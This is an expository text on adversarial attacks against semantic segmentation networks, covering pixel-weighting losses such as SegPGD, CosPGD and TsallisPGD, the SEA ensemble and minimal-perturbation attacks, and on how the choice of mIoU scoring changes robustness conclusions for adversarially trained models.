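A segmentation model is easier to attack than a detector in one respect. It outputs the highest-scoring class at every pixel, with no confidence threshold or duplicate removal, so an attacker can run PGD directly on the training loss. However, a single perturbation has to change the predicted class at 223,729 pixels in a 473 by 473 VOC crop, and at 524,288 pixels in a 1024 by 512 Cityscapes image. The earliest attacks averaged the loss over all pixels, as in training, and failed to change the prediction at many pixels where later attacks succeeded. The later attacks differ mainly in how much weight they give each pixel.

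### Why plain cross-entropy wastes effort

At a single pixel, the cross-entropy loss is −log p, where p is the probability of the correct class. PGD needs the gradient of the summed loss with respect to the image:

$$\nabla_x \sum_a L_a=\sum_a\sum_k \frac{\partial L_a}{\partial u_{ak}}\,\nabla_x u_{ak}$$

Here $a$ indexes the pixels, $k$ indexes the classes, and $u_{ak}$ is the logit of class $k$ at pixel $a$. The factor $\partial L_a/\partial u_{ak}$ determines how strongly the pixel influences the perturbation. With cross-entropy loss, its size for the correct class is $1 - p$, where $p$ is the predicted probability of that class.

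Suppose p is 0.9 at one pixel and 0.01 at another. The first pixel is still correct and has a factor of 0.1. The second is already wrong and has a factor of 0.99, so it influences the perturbation about ten times as much. When the two pixels' gradients have opposite signs, the wrong pixel usually determines the direction of PGD's step, and the correct pixel may never become misclassified.

For the same reason, the loss is a poor measure of the damage. Lowering p from 0.01 to 0.0001 at a pixel that is already wrong adds 4.6 to the summed loss without changing the output, while lowering it from 0.9 to 0.4 at a correct pixel adds only 0.8 but can make that pixel wrong. *SegPGD* (Gu, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) tracked the loss during attacks and found that pixels that were already wrong accounted for most of it. Classifiers don't have this problem, because they give one answer per image and the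 attack is over once that answer is wrong.

A simple fix is to multiply each pixel's gradient by p. The factors become 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 for the correctly classified pixel and 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099 for the misclassified one, so the correctly classified pixel now has about nine times the influence.

### Ways to reweight the pixels

SegPGD, the attack that Gu and colleagues proposed, gives correct and wrong pixels separate weights that change during the attack:

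$$L_t=\frac{1-\lambda(t)}{N}\sum_{j\ \text{correct}}L_j+\frac{\lambda(t)}{N}\sum_{k\ \text{wrong}}L_k,\qquad \lambda(t)=\frac{t-1}{2T}$$

$N$ is the number of pixels, $t$ the current step and $T$ the total number of steps. In the first step λ is 0, so only correctly classified pixels count. By the last step λ is almost 1/2, which gives correctly and wrongly classified pixels nearly equal weight. Ignoring the wrongly classified pixels throughout, as DAG does, works less well because some of them become correct again once the attack stops targeting them. Gu and colleagues also tried constant weights, which did worse than the changing ones.

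The effect of this schedule fades quickly. In a 100-step attack on the two example pixels, the wrong pixel again has the larger influence from step 20 onward.

CosPGD, by Agnihotri and colleagues, has no hard switch between correct and wrong. It multiplies each pixel's loss by the cosine similarity between the model's class probabilities and the correct label:

$$w=\frac{p_y}{\lVert p\rVert_2}$$

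where $p_y$ is the probability of the correct class and $\lVert p\rVert_2$ is the Euclidean length of the list of all class probabilities. The weight falls smoothly from 1 towards 0 as the model becomes confidently wrong. On VOC, Agnihotri and colleagues found that SegPGD's gradient changed more and more from one step to the next, while CosPGD's remained stable. After 100 steps with a budget of about 8/255, PGD left an ordinary DeepLabV3 model with 6.79% mIoU, SegPGD with 2.69% and CosPGD with almost nothing.

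The example pictures suggest that the pixels that stayed correct under PGD and SegPGD were those that truly belonged to the class these attacks assigned to most of the image. CosPGD changed the predictions for those pixels too.

Croce and colleagues proposed two other losses. Masked cross-entropy drops a pixel from the loss as soon as it is wrong:

$$L_{\text{MCE}}=\mathbb{1}\left[\arg\max_k u_k=y\right]\cdot(-\log p_y)$$

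The bracket equals 1 if the model's highest-scoring class is the correct one, and 0 otherwise. This focuses the attack entirely on correctly classified pixels, but pixels can then switch back and forth between right and wrong, a weakness that Gu and colleagues described.

Their other loss is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a bounded measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. The attack maximises the divergence between the model's probabilities $p$ and the label $e_y$, which puts a probability of 1 on the correct class:

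$$D_{\text{JS}}(p\,\|\,e_y)=\tfrac12 D_{\text{KL}}(p\,\|\,m)+\tfrac12 D_{\text{KL}}(e_y\,\|\,m),\qquad m=\tfrac12(p+e_y)$$

$D_{\text{KL}}$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio between two distributions. The derivative of the loss with respect to the logit of the correct class has a factor of size ½·p(1−p)·log((1+p)/p), where p is the probability of the correct class. This factor goes to zero as p does, so a confidently misclassified pixel loses its influence without a mask.

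TsallisPGD, which Matyasko, Lou and colleagues (2026) published in May 2026, makes the weighting adjustable. It uses the Tsallis cross-entropy, which has a parameter $q$:

$$L_q(p)=\frac{1-p^{\,1-q}}{1-q}$$

Its gradient is the ordinary cross-entropy gradient multiplied by $p^{1-q}$. As $q$ approaches 1, the weight approaches 1 and the loss becomes ordinary cross-entropy. At $q=0$ the weight is p, as in the simple fix above. The influence of a pixel, $p^{1-q}(1-p)$, is greatest at

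$$p^{*}=\frac{1-q}{2-q}$$

which is 0.5 for $q=0$ and 0.75 for $q=-2$. A lower $q$ therefore directs the attack at pixels on which the model is confidently correct.

For the two example pixels, the losses give these factors:

| Loss | Correct pixel, p = 0.9 | Wrong pixel, p = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.10 | 0.99 |
| SegPGD, first step | 0.10 | 0 |
| SegPGD, halfway | 0.075 | 0.25 |
| CosPGD | 0.099 | 0.010 |
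| Masked cross-entropy | 0.10 | 0 |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence | 0.034 | 0.023 |
| Tsallis, q = 0 | 0.09 | 0.0099 |
| Tsallis, q = −2 | 0.073 | 0.000001 |

The CosPGD row assumes that the remaining probability is on one other class and that the weight stays fixed while the attacker computes the gradient. Only the ratio within a row matters, because PGD discards the gradient's overall size. The Jensen-Shannon divergence weights the two pixels most evenly, while masking and a low $q$ give almost no weight to the misclassified pixel.

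No single $q$ works best at every perturbation size. On a PSPNet model for Cityscapes, Matyasko and colleagues got the lowest pixel accuracy (the share of pixels that the model labels correctly) with $q=-2$ at 0.25/255 and with $q=-1$ at 0.5/255 and 1/255. TsallisPGD therefore raises $q$ linearly from −2 to 1 during the attack, so it focuses first on pixels that the model labels correctly with high confidence and ends by using ordinary cross-entropy. Matyasko and colleagues chose these endpoints from six candidates on separate validation images, then used them unchanged for every model.

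An attack from January 2026 works in the opposite order. Song, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Erosion Attack for Adversarial Training to Enhance Semantic Segmentation Robustness*, first target correct pixels on which the model is unsure, with a confidence below about 0.8, and then extend the attack to more confident ones. The confidence limit at step $t$ is

$$\tau_t=1-(1-\tau_0)\,e^{-\beta t}$$

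With Song and colleagues' settings, τ₀ = 0.8 and β = 0.8, the limit is 0.91 after one step and 0.996 after five. From then on, the attack is close to masked cross-entropy with extra weight on foreground pixels. On VOC, it lowered mIoU further than PGD, SegPGD and CosPGD at every step count they tested, from 3 to 50. The foreground weight may explain much of this, since 20 of the 21 VOC classes are foreground. They did not compare their attack with TsallisPGD or with the losses of Croce and colleagues, so it is unclear which order works better.

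### How much the choice of loss matters

Matyasko and colleagues ran six losses on seven models for VOC, Cityscapes and ADE20K, with three budgets each, which makes 21 settings. Every attack had 300 steps, one random start and the same optimiser, APGD, so only the loss differed. They ranked the losses from 1 (strongest) to 6 in each setting and averaged the ranks. The last column gives the pixel accuracy of an adversarially trained VOC model, the same one that lost nearly all its mIoU at 12/255 in the budget tests by Croce and colleagues:

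| Loss | Average rank, pixel accuracy | Average rank, mIoU | Accuracy at 12/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 5.95 | 5.86 | 53.1 |
| SegPGD | 4.05 | 3.52 | 35.9 |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence | 3.71 | 3.86 | 38.4 |
| CosPGD | 2.81 | 2.57 | 34.6 |
| Masked cross-entropy | 2.43 | 2.76 | 31.5 |
| TsallisPGD | 1.38 | 1.57 | 30.7 |

The choice of loss alone changes this model's score by 22.4 points. At 12/255, the model gets more than two thirds of pixels wrong, but an evaluator who used cross-entropy would conclude that it still labels most of them correctly.

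Most of the improvement comes from using a reweighted loss, whichever one it is. TsallisPGD gains less than a point over masked cross-entropy here, and average ranks don't show how small such gaps are. It was the weaker of the two on an adversarially trained Cityscapes model at 1/255, where it left 4.1% of pixels correct and masked cross-entropy left 2.7%. At smaller budgets, the choice of loss can matter very little. On the VOC model at 4/255, all six scores lie between 88.7% and 89.2%.

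The optimiser can matter as much as the loss. Croce and colleagues attacked the same VOC model with some of the same losses, and their scores for masked cross-entropy (31.5%) and the Jensen-Shannon divergence (38.6%) nearly match those in the table. But their score for CosPGD was 56.6%, 22 points higher than in the table, and their score for SegPGD was 45.3%. They ran these two attacks using plain PGD with a fixed step size, but used APGD for their own losses. They also had to rewrite both attacks because no code was available, and they describe CosPGD's weight with a different function for turning logits into probabilities.

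In their results SegPGD is stronger than CosPGD, while Matyasko and colleagues rank CosPGD higher. Some of the advantage that Croce and colleagues reported for their own losses therefore probably came from the optimiser. Readers cannot properly compare a paper's score with others if the paper names only the loss used in its attack.

### SEA: combining several attacks

SEA, the Semantic Ensemble Attack by Croce and colleagues, is the closest equivalent of AutoAttack for segmentation. It runs three attacks of 300 steps each. Two use masked cross-entropy and the Jensen-Shannon divergence to lower pixel accuracy. The third targets mIoU, which an attacker can't optimise one image at a time because evaluators pool the pixel counts over the whole test set.

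Croce and colleagues solved this with an upper bound. If $N_s$ is the number of pixels whose true class is $s$, and $K$ the number of classes, then

$$\text{mIoU}=\frac1K\sum_s\frac{TP_s}{TP_s+FP_s+FN_s}\ \le\ \frac1K\sum_s\frac{TP_s}{N_s}$$

because $N_s=TP_s+FN_s$ and leaving out the false positives can only make each fraction larger. The right-hand side is the average accuracy per class. Each correct pixel of class $s$ adds a fixed amount proportional to $1/N_s$ to it, whatever happens in other images. The third attack therefore uses masked cross-entropy and divides each pixel's loss by the size of its class. In the earlier example with 20 dog pixels and 80 background pixels, mIoU was 0.74 and the bound is (0.75 + 0.94)/2 = 0.84. The bound is not tight, but lowering it far enough forces mIoU down as well.

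All three attacks start with a larger perturbation budget than the intended one. Croce and colleagues noticed that attacks sometimes got stuck at the intended budget, but larger budgets eventually brought accuracy to zero, so the gradients were informative. For a budget of 8/255, SEA takes 90 steps at 16/255, clips the perturbation to 12/255 for another 90 steps, then clips it to 8/255 for the last 120. With the same total number of steps, this beat both a single long run and three shorter runs from random starts in almost every case.

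For pixel accuracy, SEA keeps the most damaging of the three perturbations for each image. For mIoU, as for a detector's mAP, the images can't be treated separately, and trying every combination would take far too long. SEA starts with the single attack that gives the lowest mIoU. It then goes through the images in random order and switches an image to another attack whenever that lowers the mIoU, until no switch helps. This usually takes 5 to 10 passes, and it needs very little computation because each trial only adds and subtracts pixel counts. The result may not be the lowest possible mIoU, but an attacker could reach every score it finds.

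On the robust VOC model, the ensemble was stronger than its parts. Each cell gives pixel accuracy and mIoU in percent:

| Attack | 4/255 | 8/255 | 12/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masked cross-entropy | 89.2 / 65.9 | 74.0 / 40.6 | 31.5 / 10.3 |
| Masked, balanced by class | 90.4 / 67.4 | 77.4 / 38.4 | 36.9 / 6.7 |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence | 88.7 / 64.9 | 73.9 / 41.3 | 38.6 / 15.1 |
| SEA | 88.6 / 64.9 | 71.7 / 34.6 | 28.1 / 5.5 |

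The Jensen-Shannon divergence is the best single loss for reducing pixel accuracy at 4/255, but masked cross-entropy is much better at 12/255. Croce and colleagues suspect that a large budget pushes misclassified pixels so far from being correct again that the attack can safely ignore them. With a small budget, many of these pixels are borderline, so it helps to keep them in the loss.

Extending the attacks from 300 to 500 steps lowered SEA's scores by only about 0.1 points, and three runs with different random starts gave nearly identical results, so the attacks had probably converged.

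At 12/255, SEA reaches 28.1%, lower than TsallisPGD's 30.7%, but it takes three times as many steps. Matyasko and colleagues compared only single attacks and left out the class-balanced loss, which alone reduces this model's mIoU to 6.7% at 12/255, compared with 9.7% for TsallisPGD. Evaluators who report mIoU should include an attack aimed at mIoU. Adding TsallisPGD to SEA would be a sensible next test.

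Halmosi and colleagues found that an even more varied set of attacks helps. They ran ten attacks on every image, including four that use losses from an earlier version of SEA and two of their own. Their own two use Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each colour value separately. One maximises plain cross-entropy, and the other lowers the cosine similarity between the model's logits and the correct labels.

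On an ordinary DeepLabV3 for Cityscapes at 8/255, the cosine attack reduced the average mIoU per image to 0.00%, while the four SEA losses left between 0.7% and 1.7%. On a DeepLabV3 trained entirely on images attacked with SegPGD, the strongest single attack was plain cross-entropy with Adam, which left 23.1%. The best SEA loss left 25.1%, and all ten attacks together left 21.8%. Cross-entropy is usually the weakest loss when every loss uses the same optimiser, but with a different optimiser it can beat the specialised losses on some models.

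### Attacks that seek the smallest sufficient perturbation

Instead of fixing a budget, an evaluator can ask how small a perturbation is enough to ruin the output. Rony, Pesquet and Ben Ayed (2022), in *Proximal Splitting Adversarial Attack for Semantic Segmentation*, count an attack as successful if at least 99% of the labelled pixels are wrong. Their attack, ALMAProx, looks for the perturbation with the lowest ℓ∞ norm that achieves this:

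$$\min_{\delta}\ \lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\quad\text{subject to}\quad \frac{\text{wrong pixels}}{\text{labelled pixels}}\ \ge\ 0.99$$

ALMAProx treats each pixel as a separate constraint, so a full-size Cityscapes image has about two million. Each constraint has its own penalty, which the attack adjusts as it runs so that pixels the model still classifies correctly count for more. Each step first moves along the gradient to reduce the penalties, then shrinks the perturbation by clipping its largest changes to a lower common limit. Over 500 steps, the attack also gradually drops the 1% of pixels that are hardest to misclassify, which would otherwise require a larger perturbation.

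The table gives the median perturbation size, in brightness levels, that each attack needed on ordinary models. Rony and colleagues counted a failure as 255, so a median of 255 means the attack failed on at least half of the images.

| Attack | DeepLabV3+, VOC | DeepLabV3+, Cityscapes | SegFormer, Cityscapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, cross-entropy | 80.10 | 255 | 255 |
| PGD, difference of logits ratio | 7.22 | 17.75 | 84.22 |
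| DAG | 5.69 | 6.30 | 8.83 |
| ALMAProx | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.33 |

Judged by DAG alone, this DeepLabV3+ would seem to withstand changes of several brightness levels on Cityscapes, about 26 times as much as it can. However, as with the smallest budgets, rounding would erase many of the perturbations found by Rony and colleagues' attack, and they acknowledge that it does not produce valid 8-bit images.

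The 99% target suits models that fail completely, but it is not very informative about a model that misclassifies half of the pixels at a modest perturbation budget. *On Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models* (2023) uses this kind of attack and records both the pixel error and the smallest perturbation that each attack found, so its results can also show how large a perturbation lower error levels require.

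ALMAProx is much less reliable on adversarially trained models. Croce and colleagues tested it against their robust model on 160 VOC images, allowing perturbations of up to 32/255. ALMAProx missed the 99% target on 77% of the images, while masked cross-entropy with APGD reached the target on every image, in fewer steps. On the ordinary version of the model, the two attacks performed about equally well.

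Evaluators can also clip ALMAProx's perturbation to a fixed budget, as Halmosi and colleagues did, but the clipped attack tends to be weak on robust models. If the attack needs 20/255 to make 99% of the pixels wrong, clipping its perturbation to 8/255 gives one that was not optimised for that budget. On the DeepLabV3 trained with SegPGD, clipped ALMAProx reduced mIoU only from 32.7% to 30.5%.

### Why segmentation once looked inherently robust

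Early evaluations used few attack steps. Arnab and colleagues used a rule from work on classifiers to set the number of steps, giving 2 steps for a budget of one brightness level and 10 steps for a budget of eight. They wrote of "inherent robustness" when comparing segmentation models, and suggested which ones to prefer in safety-critical systems.

According to Matyasko and colleagues, the early results led people to think that segmentation models were inherently more robust than classifiers. Gu and colleagues describe the belief more narrowly, as the view that ordinary segmentation models resist transfer attacks. Arnab and colleagues had found that rescaling the image removed much of the perturbations' effect, and Xie and colleagues had found that perturbations transferred poorly between different networks. Gu and colleagues later showed that an attacker can make perturbations transfer better.

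Much of the apparent robustness comes from attacking with too few steps. Gu and colleagues trained a PSPNet on Cityscapes with three-step PGD, then attacked it with PGD at 8/255. Its mIoU was 28.8% after 10 steps, 17.3% after 20, 9.3% after 40 and 4.0% after 100. An evaluator who stopped at 10 steps would have reported a moderately robust model. Later re-evaluations of published robust models found similarly large drops.

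Rony and colleagues also say that their results contradict those of Arnab and colleagues, whose models kept about 50% mIoU at 1/255. ALMAProx reduced a DeepLabV3+ on Cityscapes to 2.1% mIoU at 0.55/255. The two studies used different models, and Rony and colleagues attacked full-size images, so the choice of attack may not explain the whole difference. Still, the two-step attack that Arnab and colleagues used at 1/255 was clearly a weak test.

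Some researchers still use short attacks. In 2026, Song and colleagues tested their adversarially trained models with PGD runs of 10 and 20 steps. Their most robust DeepLabV3 on VOC had 39.9% mIoU after 10 steps and 26.6% after 20, so the attack had not converged when they stopped.

### Targeted and universal attacks on Cityscapes

An untargeted attack can make the model label a street as a patchwork of unrelated classes, which a simple plausibility check might catch, but a targeted attack can make it predict a believable scene. Rony and colleagues built such a target for Cityscapes by taking the most common class at each pixel position over the training set and smoothing the result. The target is a typical street layout unrelated to the input image.

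ALMAProx needed a median of 1.15 brightness levels to impose this layout on DeepLabV3+, almost five times what an untargeted attack needed. SegFormer had required the larger perturbation in the untargeted test, but here 0.65 levels were enough. Which model is more robust can therefore depend on the attacker's goal. On VOC the natural target is all background, which took only 0.25 levels on DeepLabV3+, slightly less than an untargeted attack.

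The same reweighting ideas apply to targeted attacks, with the direction reversed. CosPGD gives less weight to pixels already close to the target class, so the attack concentrates on the rest.

All of these attacks compute a new perturbation for each image. A universal attack computes one perturbation in advance and adds it to every image, including ones the attacker has never seen. *Universal Adversarial Perturbations Against Semantic Image Segmentation* (Metzen et al., 2017) tested two kinds of universal attack on Cityscapes. The first used barely visible perturbations to make the model output nearly the same fixed street scene for arbitrary images. The second removed all pedestrians from the output while leaving the rest of the segmentation mostly unchanged.

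A universal perturbation has to work on many images, so Gu and colleagues expect it to do less damage than one computed for a particular image. That makes it a poor way to estimate a model's worst case. But it would suit an attacker who can alter a camera's signal and has no time to compute a new perturbation for every frame.

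## Scoring an attacked segmentation model

A segmentation model predicts a class for every pixel of every attacked test image. Evaluators can turn these predictions into a score in several ways, and two reasonable ways can lead to opposite conclusions from the same attacked images.

### Pooling pixels or averaging over images

Class-wise mIoU, the usual score, pools the pixel counts of each class over all images before dividing:

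$$\text{class-wise mIoU}=\frac1C\sum_{c=1}^{C}\frac{\sum_{n} TP_{cn}}{\sum_{n}\left(TP_{cn}+FP_{cn}+FN_{cn}\right)}$$

Image-wise mIoU divides within each image and then averages:

$$\text{image-wise mIoU}=\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\frac1C\sum_{c=1}^{C}\frac{TP_{cn}}{TP_{cn}+FP_{cn}+FN_{cn}}$$

$N$ is the number of images, $C$ the number of classes, and $TP_{cn}$, $FP_{cn}$ and $FN_{cn}$ are the pixel counts for class $c$ in image $n$.

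Suppose an evaluator attacks two VOC photographs of 500 by 375 pixels. The first shows a large bird. The predicted and true regions together cover 95,000 pixels and share 85,000, so the IoU is 0.895. The second shows a bird of 1,000 pixels, which the attack erases from the prediction, so the IoU is 0. Pixel accuracy over both photographs is 97.1%, because only 11,000 of the 375,000 pixels are wrong. The bird class's pooled IoU is 85,000/96,000 = 0.885. Its image-wise IoU, averaged over the two photographs, is (0.895 + 0)/2 = 0.447. Losing the small bird lowers the image-wise score far more than the other two scores.

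In the image-wise formula, the IoU for "sheep" is 0/0 if a photograph contains no sheep and the model predicts none. *Revisiting Evaluation Metrics for Semantic Segmentation* (Wang, Berman and colleagues, 2023) leaves a class out of an image's average whenever it is missing from the true labels, even if the model predicts it. An evaluator could instead count such a false prediction as a zero. If the attack on the small bird also turns five background pixels into "sheep", the photograph scores 0.50 under the first rule (the mean of bird and background) and 0.33 under the second. Anyone who reports image-wise mIoU should therefore state which rule they used.

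The abbreviations are also easy to confuse. Halmosi and colleagues write CmIoU for the pooled score and NmIoU for the image-wise one. Wang, Berman and colleagues use a superscript C for a score that is not pooled, which averages each class's IoU over images and then averages across classes.

Averaging over images doesn't entirely remove the bias towards large objects, because each image still pools all objects of the same class. In one Cityscapes image, the side mirror of a nearby car covers about 2,000 pixels, twice as many as a whole car in another image. For datasets that label each object separately, Wang, Berman and colleagues propose computing an IoU for each object. The correct and missed pixels of each object can be counted exactly, but a false "car" pixel doesn't belong to any particular car, so they divide the false pixels among the cars in proportion to their size.

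On unaltered images, the choice of score rarely changes which model looks better. Wang, Berman and colleagues trained 15 networks on 12 datasets and found only small differences between the pooled and image-level rankings. However, a score that covers only the worst images can be 0% without any attack. On PASCAL Context, all 15 models averaged between 46% and 60%, but every model got 0% on the worst 1% of images for each class. Evaluators who look at the worst cases under attack therefore need the clean results for comparison.

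### The ratio of attacked to clean IoU

Models also differ in how well they segment unaltered images. To allow for this, Arnab and colleagues adapted a relative measure from image classification, the IoU ratio:

$$\text{IoU ratio}=\frac{\text{IoU on attacked images}}{\text{IoU on clean images}}$$

They calculated both values over the whole dataset, so the ratio is also biased towards large objects. A model whose score falls from 80% to 40% has a ratio of 50%, and one whose score falls from 40% to 24% has a ratio of 60%. The second model loses a smaller share of its score, but the first still segments the attacked images much better. At the extreme, a model that labels every pixel as background has a ratio of 100%, because no attack can change its output.

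Arnab and colleagues found that the ratio and the attacked IoU usually ranked their models in the same order. SegNet was an exception under one-step FGSM with a budget of 8 brightness levels on VOC, where it had the lowest attacked IoU but not the lowest ratio.

The two measures disagree more often when adversarial training lowers the clean score. Song and colleagues trained one DeepLabV3 for VOC with seven-step PGD and another with their own attack. Under 20-step PGD, the first model's score fell from 65.8% to 25.1%, and the second's fell from 71.5% to 26.6%. The second model scores higher both with and without the attack, but its ratio of attacked to clean score is lower, at 37.2% against 38.2%. A developer can raise the ratio by making a model worse on clean images, so a paper that gives the ratio should also give both scores.

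### Twenty-two robust models under ten attacks

Halmosi and colleagues used both kinds of mIoU to re-evaluate published defences because they suspected that several adversarially trained segmentation models were not robust and that earlier tests had been too weak. These models had almost the same clean scores as ordinary ones, whereas robust classifiers usually lose clean accuracy.

They tested 22 adversarially trained models. Twenty were PSPNet or DeepLabV3 models for VOC or Cityscapes, and they differed in the training attack and in the share of training images that were attacked:

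- Four used DDC-AT, a 2021 method by Xu, Zhao and Jia that makes half of each training batch attacked images.
- Eight used PGD, four with half of the images attacked and four with all of them attacked.
- Eight used SegPGD, with the same two proportions.

The other two were the VOC models of Croce and colleagues. Halmosi and colleagues call these models SEA-AT, but Croce and colleagues trained them with PGD and used SEA only for testing.

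Halmosi and colleagues ran ten attacks on every model, each with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. To score pixel accuracy, they kept, for each image, the attack that left the fewest correct pixels. For both image-wise and class-wise mIoU, they kept the attack that gave the image the lowest mIoU. This finds the lowest image-wise mIoU that the ten attacks can produce, but not necessarily the lowest class-wise mIoU.

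These are the results for PSPNet, with the clean score before the slash and the attacked score after it, in percent:

| Training | VOC, accuracy | VOC, class-wise mIoU | VOC, image-wise mIoU | Cityscapes, accuracy | Cityscapes, class-wise mIoU | Cityscapes, image-wise mIoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images only | 91.9 / 0.0 | 68.9 / 0.0 | 70.7 / 0.0 | 93.1 / 0.0 | 66.3 / 0.0 | 52.6 / 0.0 |
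| Half attacked, DDC-AT | 91.4 / 0.0 | 67.5 / 0.0 | 69.3 / 0.0 | 92.8 / 0.0 | 63.9 / 0.0 | 51.0 / 0.0 |
| Half attacked, PGD | 91.2 / 0.5 | 66.7 / 0.1 | 68.5 / 0.1 | 92.5 / 0.0 | 61.9 / 0.0 | 49.1 / 0.0 |
| Half attacked, SegPGD | 88.2 / 0.2 | 51.6 / 0.0 | 55.8 / 0.1 | 91.8 / 0.0 | 59.7 / 0.0 | 47.3 / 0.0 |
| All attacked, PGD | 79.3 / 39.3 | 24.3 / 5.4 | 37.0 / 11.4 | 83.8 / 51.5 | 32.7 / 16.4 | 33.1 / 17.6 |
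| All attacked, SegPGD | 79.1 / 46.2 | 23.3 / 5.9 | 36.1 / 13.3 | 83.3 / 69.8 | 31.2 / 20.3 | 32.4 / 22.7 |

The models trained on half clean and half attacked images fell to about zero on both datasets, whichever score is used. The DeepLabV3 results are similar. Halmosi and colleagues also looked for the smallest perturbation that ruins the output. Ordinary models withstood changes below about 0.25/255, and those trained with DDC-AT or half-attacked SegPGD batches withstood changes below about 0.5/255. Both limits are under one brightness level, so the difference has no practical value.

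The evidence is strong for DDC-AT. Halmosi and colleagues used the developers' own weights, and Croce and colleagues independently reduced the DDC-AT PSPNet for VOC to 0.1% mIoU at a budget of only 2/255. The evidence is weaker for SegPGD training. Gu and colleagues had reported 17.0% mIoU on VOC for a PSPNet trained this way after a 100-step attack, but their trained models weren't public, so Halmosi and colleagues trained new ones with the released code.

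Training only on attacked images gave some robustness but cut PSPNet's clean class-wise mIoU on VOC from 69% to about 24%. Results from Croce and colleagues suggest that this drop is avoidable. They also trained a PSPNet only on attacked images, but started from an ImageNet backbone that was already robust, and the model reached 68.9% on clean images and 11.2% at 8/255. The backbone may not account for the whole difference, because they used a training budget of 4/255, half that of Halmosi and colleagues.

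Training on a set of attacked images does not guarantee robustness either. When Croce and colleagues trained another model, UPerNet, from an ordinary backbone for 50 epochs with two attack steps per image, its mIoU at 4/255 was 0.1%. With five steps it was 59.0%, and with two steps but 300 epochs it was 59.6%. So the share of attacked images is only one of several settings that matter, and Halmosi and colleagues tested only two shares.

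### No single attack is enough

Halmosi and colleagues also list the results attack by attack. This table gives the image-wise mIoU of four DeepLabV3 models on Cityscapes:

| Attack | Ordinary | DDC-AT | All attacked, PGD | All attacked, SegPGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.18 | 49.63 | 33.37 | 32.68 |
| Cross-entropy with Adam | 1.39 | 1.09 | 20.66 | 23.11 |
| Cosine similarity with Adam | 0.00 | 0.64 | 22.58 | 25.40 |
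| SEA, Jensen-Shannon divergence | 0.67 | 0.74 | 17.15 | 25.14 |
| SEA, masked cross-entropy | 1.51 | 1.03 | 18.13 | 26.23 |
| SEA, masked spherical loss | 1.53 | 0.73 | 20.95 | 28.41 |
| SEA, balanced cross-entropy | 1.73 | 2.81 | 17.74 | 25.48 |
| ALMAProx, clipped | 1.87 | 1.35 | 30.86 | 30.53 |
| DAG, small steps | 5.48 | 45.29 | 33.51 | 32.80 |
| DAG, larger steps | 1.04 | 20.80 | 33.51 | 32.80 |
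| PDPGD, clipped | 1.48 | 11.22 | 32.34 | 31.87 |
| Worst result per image | 0.00 | 0.02 | 15.86 | 21.82 |

The cosine attack leaves the DDC-AT model with almost none of its clean score, but an evaluator who used only DAG with small steps would conclude that the model keeps 91% of it. The two models trained only on attacked images score slightly higher under DAG than on clean images, a clear sign that the attack failed.

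The strongest attack varies by model and image. Against the SegPGD-trained PSPNet for Cityscapes, cross-entropy with Adam was the strongest attack on 67% of images. Against the smaller SEA-AT model for VOC, it was strongest on only 9%, while the Jensen-Shannon attack was strongest on 46%.

Using all ten attacks affects the exact score more than the overall verdict. Any of the first seven attacks in the table alone would have shown that the DDC-AT model isn't robust. For the two models with some robustness, keeping the worst result per image lowered the score by 1.3 points more than the best single attack did.

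### The effect of background pixels

Background makes up 74% of the pixels in the VOC validation set, so a model that labels every pixel as background would have a pixel accuracy of 74% under any attack. No VOC model in the study does as well under attack. The two SEA-AT models come closest, at 71.8% and 70.6%. The constant model is useless, and its class-wise mIoU reflects this. It is only 3.5%, the average of a background IoU of 0.74 and twenty zeros. By the same measure, the two PSPNets trained only on attacked images are hardly better under attack, at 5.4% and 5.9%.

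Halmosi and colleagues recalculated the scores without the pixels whose true label is background. This lowered the accuracy of the PSPNet trained only on PGD-attacked images from 79.3% to 40.6% before the attack and from 39.3% to 8.2% after it. They conclude that such models essentially learn to predict and protect the background.

Leaving out the background can also raise a score. For the smaller SEA-AT model under attack, it lowers pixel accuracy from 71.8% to 53.0% but raises class-wise mIoU from 32.8% to 43.1%. If the attack makes the model label a patch of grass as "dog", those pixels count as false positives for the dog class unless the evaluator ignores the background. Foreground-only mIoU is therefore a poor measure of an attack that fills background areas with objects.

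Counting background as a second class also brings the image-wise score for the two bird photographs much closer to the class-wise score. The image-wise mIoU is then 0.70 and the class-wise mIoU is 0.92.

### Large and small objects in the SEA-AT models

The SEA-AT models are the best in the study by the usual scores. They use UPerNet with a ConvNeXt backbone in two sizes, "tiny" and "small". The table gives clean and attacked scores on VOC in percent:

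| Score | Tiny | Small |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel accuracy | 92.75 / 71.84 | 93.10 / 70.57 |
| Pixel accuracy, no background | 86.39 / 52.99 | 88.53 / 55.50 |
| Class-wise mIoU | 72.09 / 32.79 | 73.53 / 32.66 |
| Class-wise mIoU, no background | 79.68 / 43.14 | 81.76 / 43.76 |
| Image-wise mIoU | 74.07 / 13.20 | 75.11 / 12.89 |
| Image-wise mIoU, no background | 42.29 / 7.31 | 43.48 / 7.51 |

Under attack, the tiny model keeps 77% of its clean pixel accuracy, 45% of its class-wise mIoU and 18% of its image-wise mIoU. The choice of score also changes how it compares with other models. Its class-wise mIoU under attack is 32.8%, against 5.9% for the PSPNet trained only on SegPGD-attacked images, but their image-wise scores are nearly equal, at 13.2% and 13.3%.

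Halmosi and colleagues attribute the gap to a bias towards large objects. They think the SEA-AT models learn to segment the largest objects correctly under attack at the expense of small ones. On two example photographs, the attacks erased the small birds completely but left much of a large bird, especially in the output of the tiny SEA-AT model. In all their other models with some robustness, the image-wise score under attack was higher than the class-wise score.

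The class-wise result is well supported, because Croce and colleagues had measured nearly the same scores for the tiny model with SEA alone. But they had trained the model with a perturbation budget of 4/255, and both groups tested it at twice that size.

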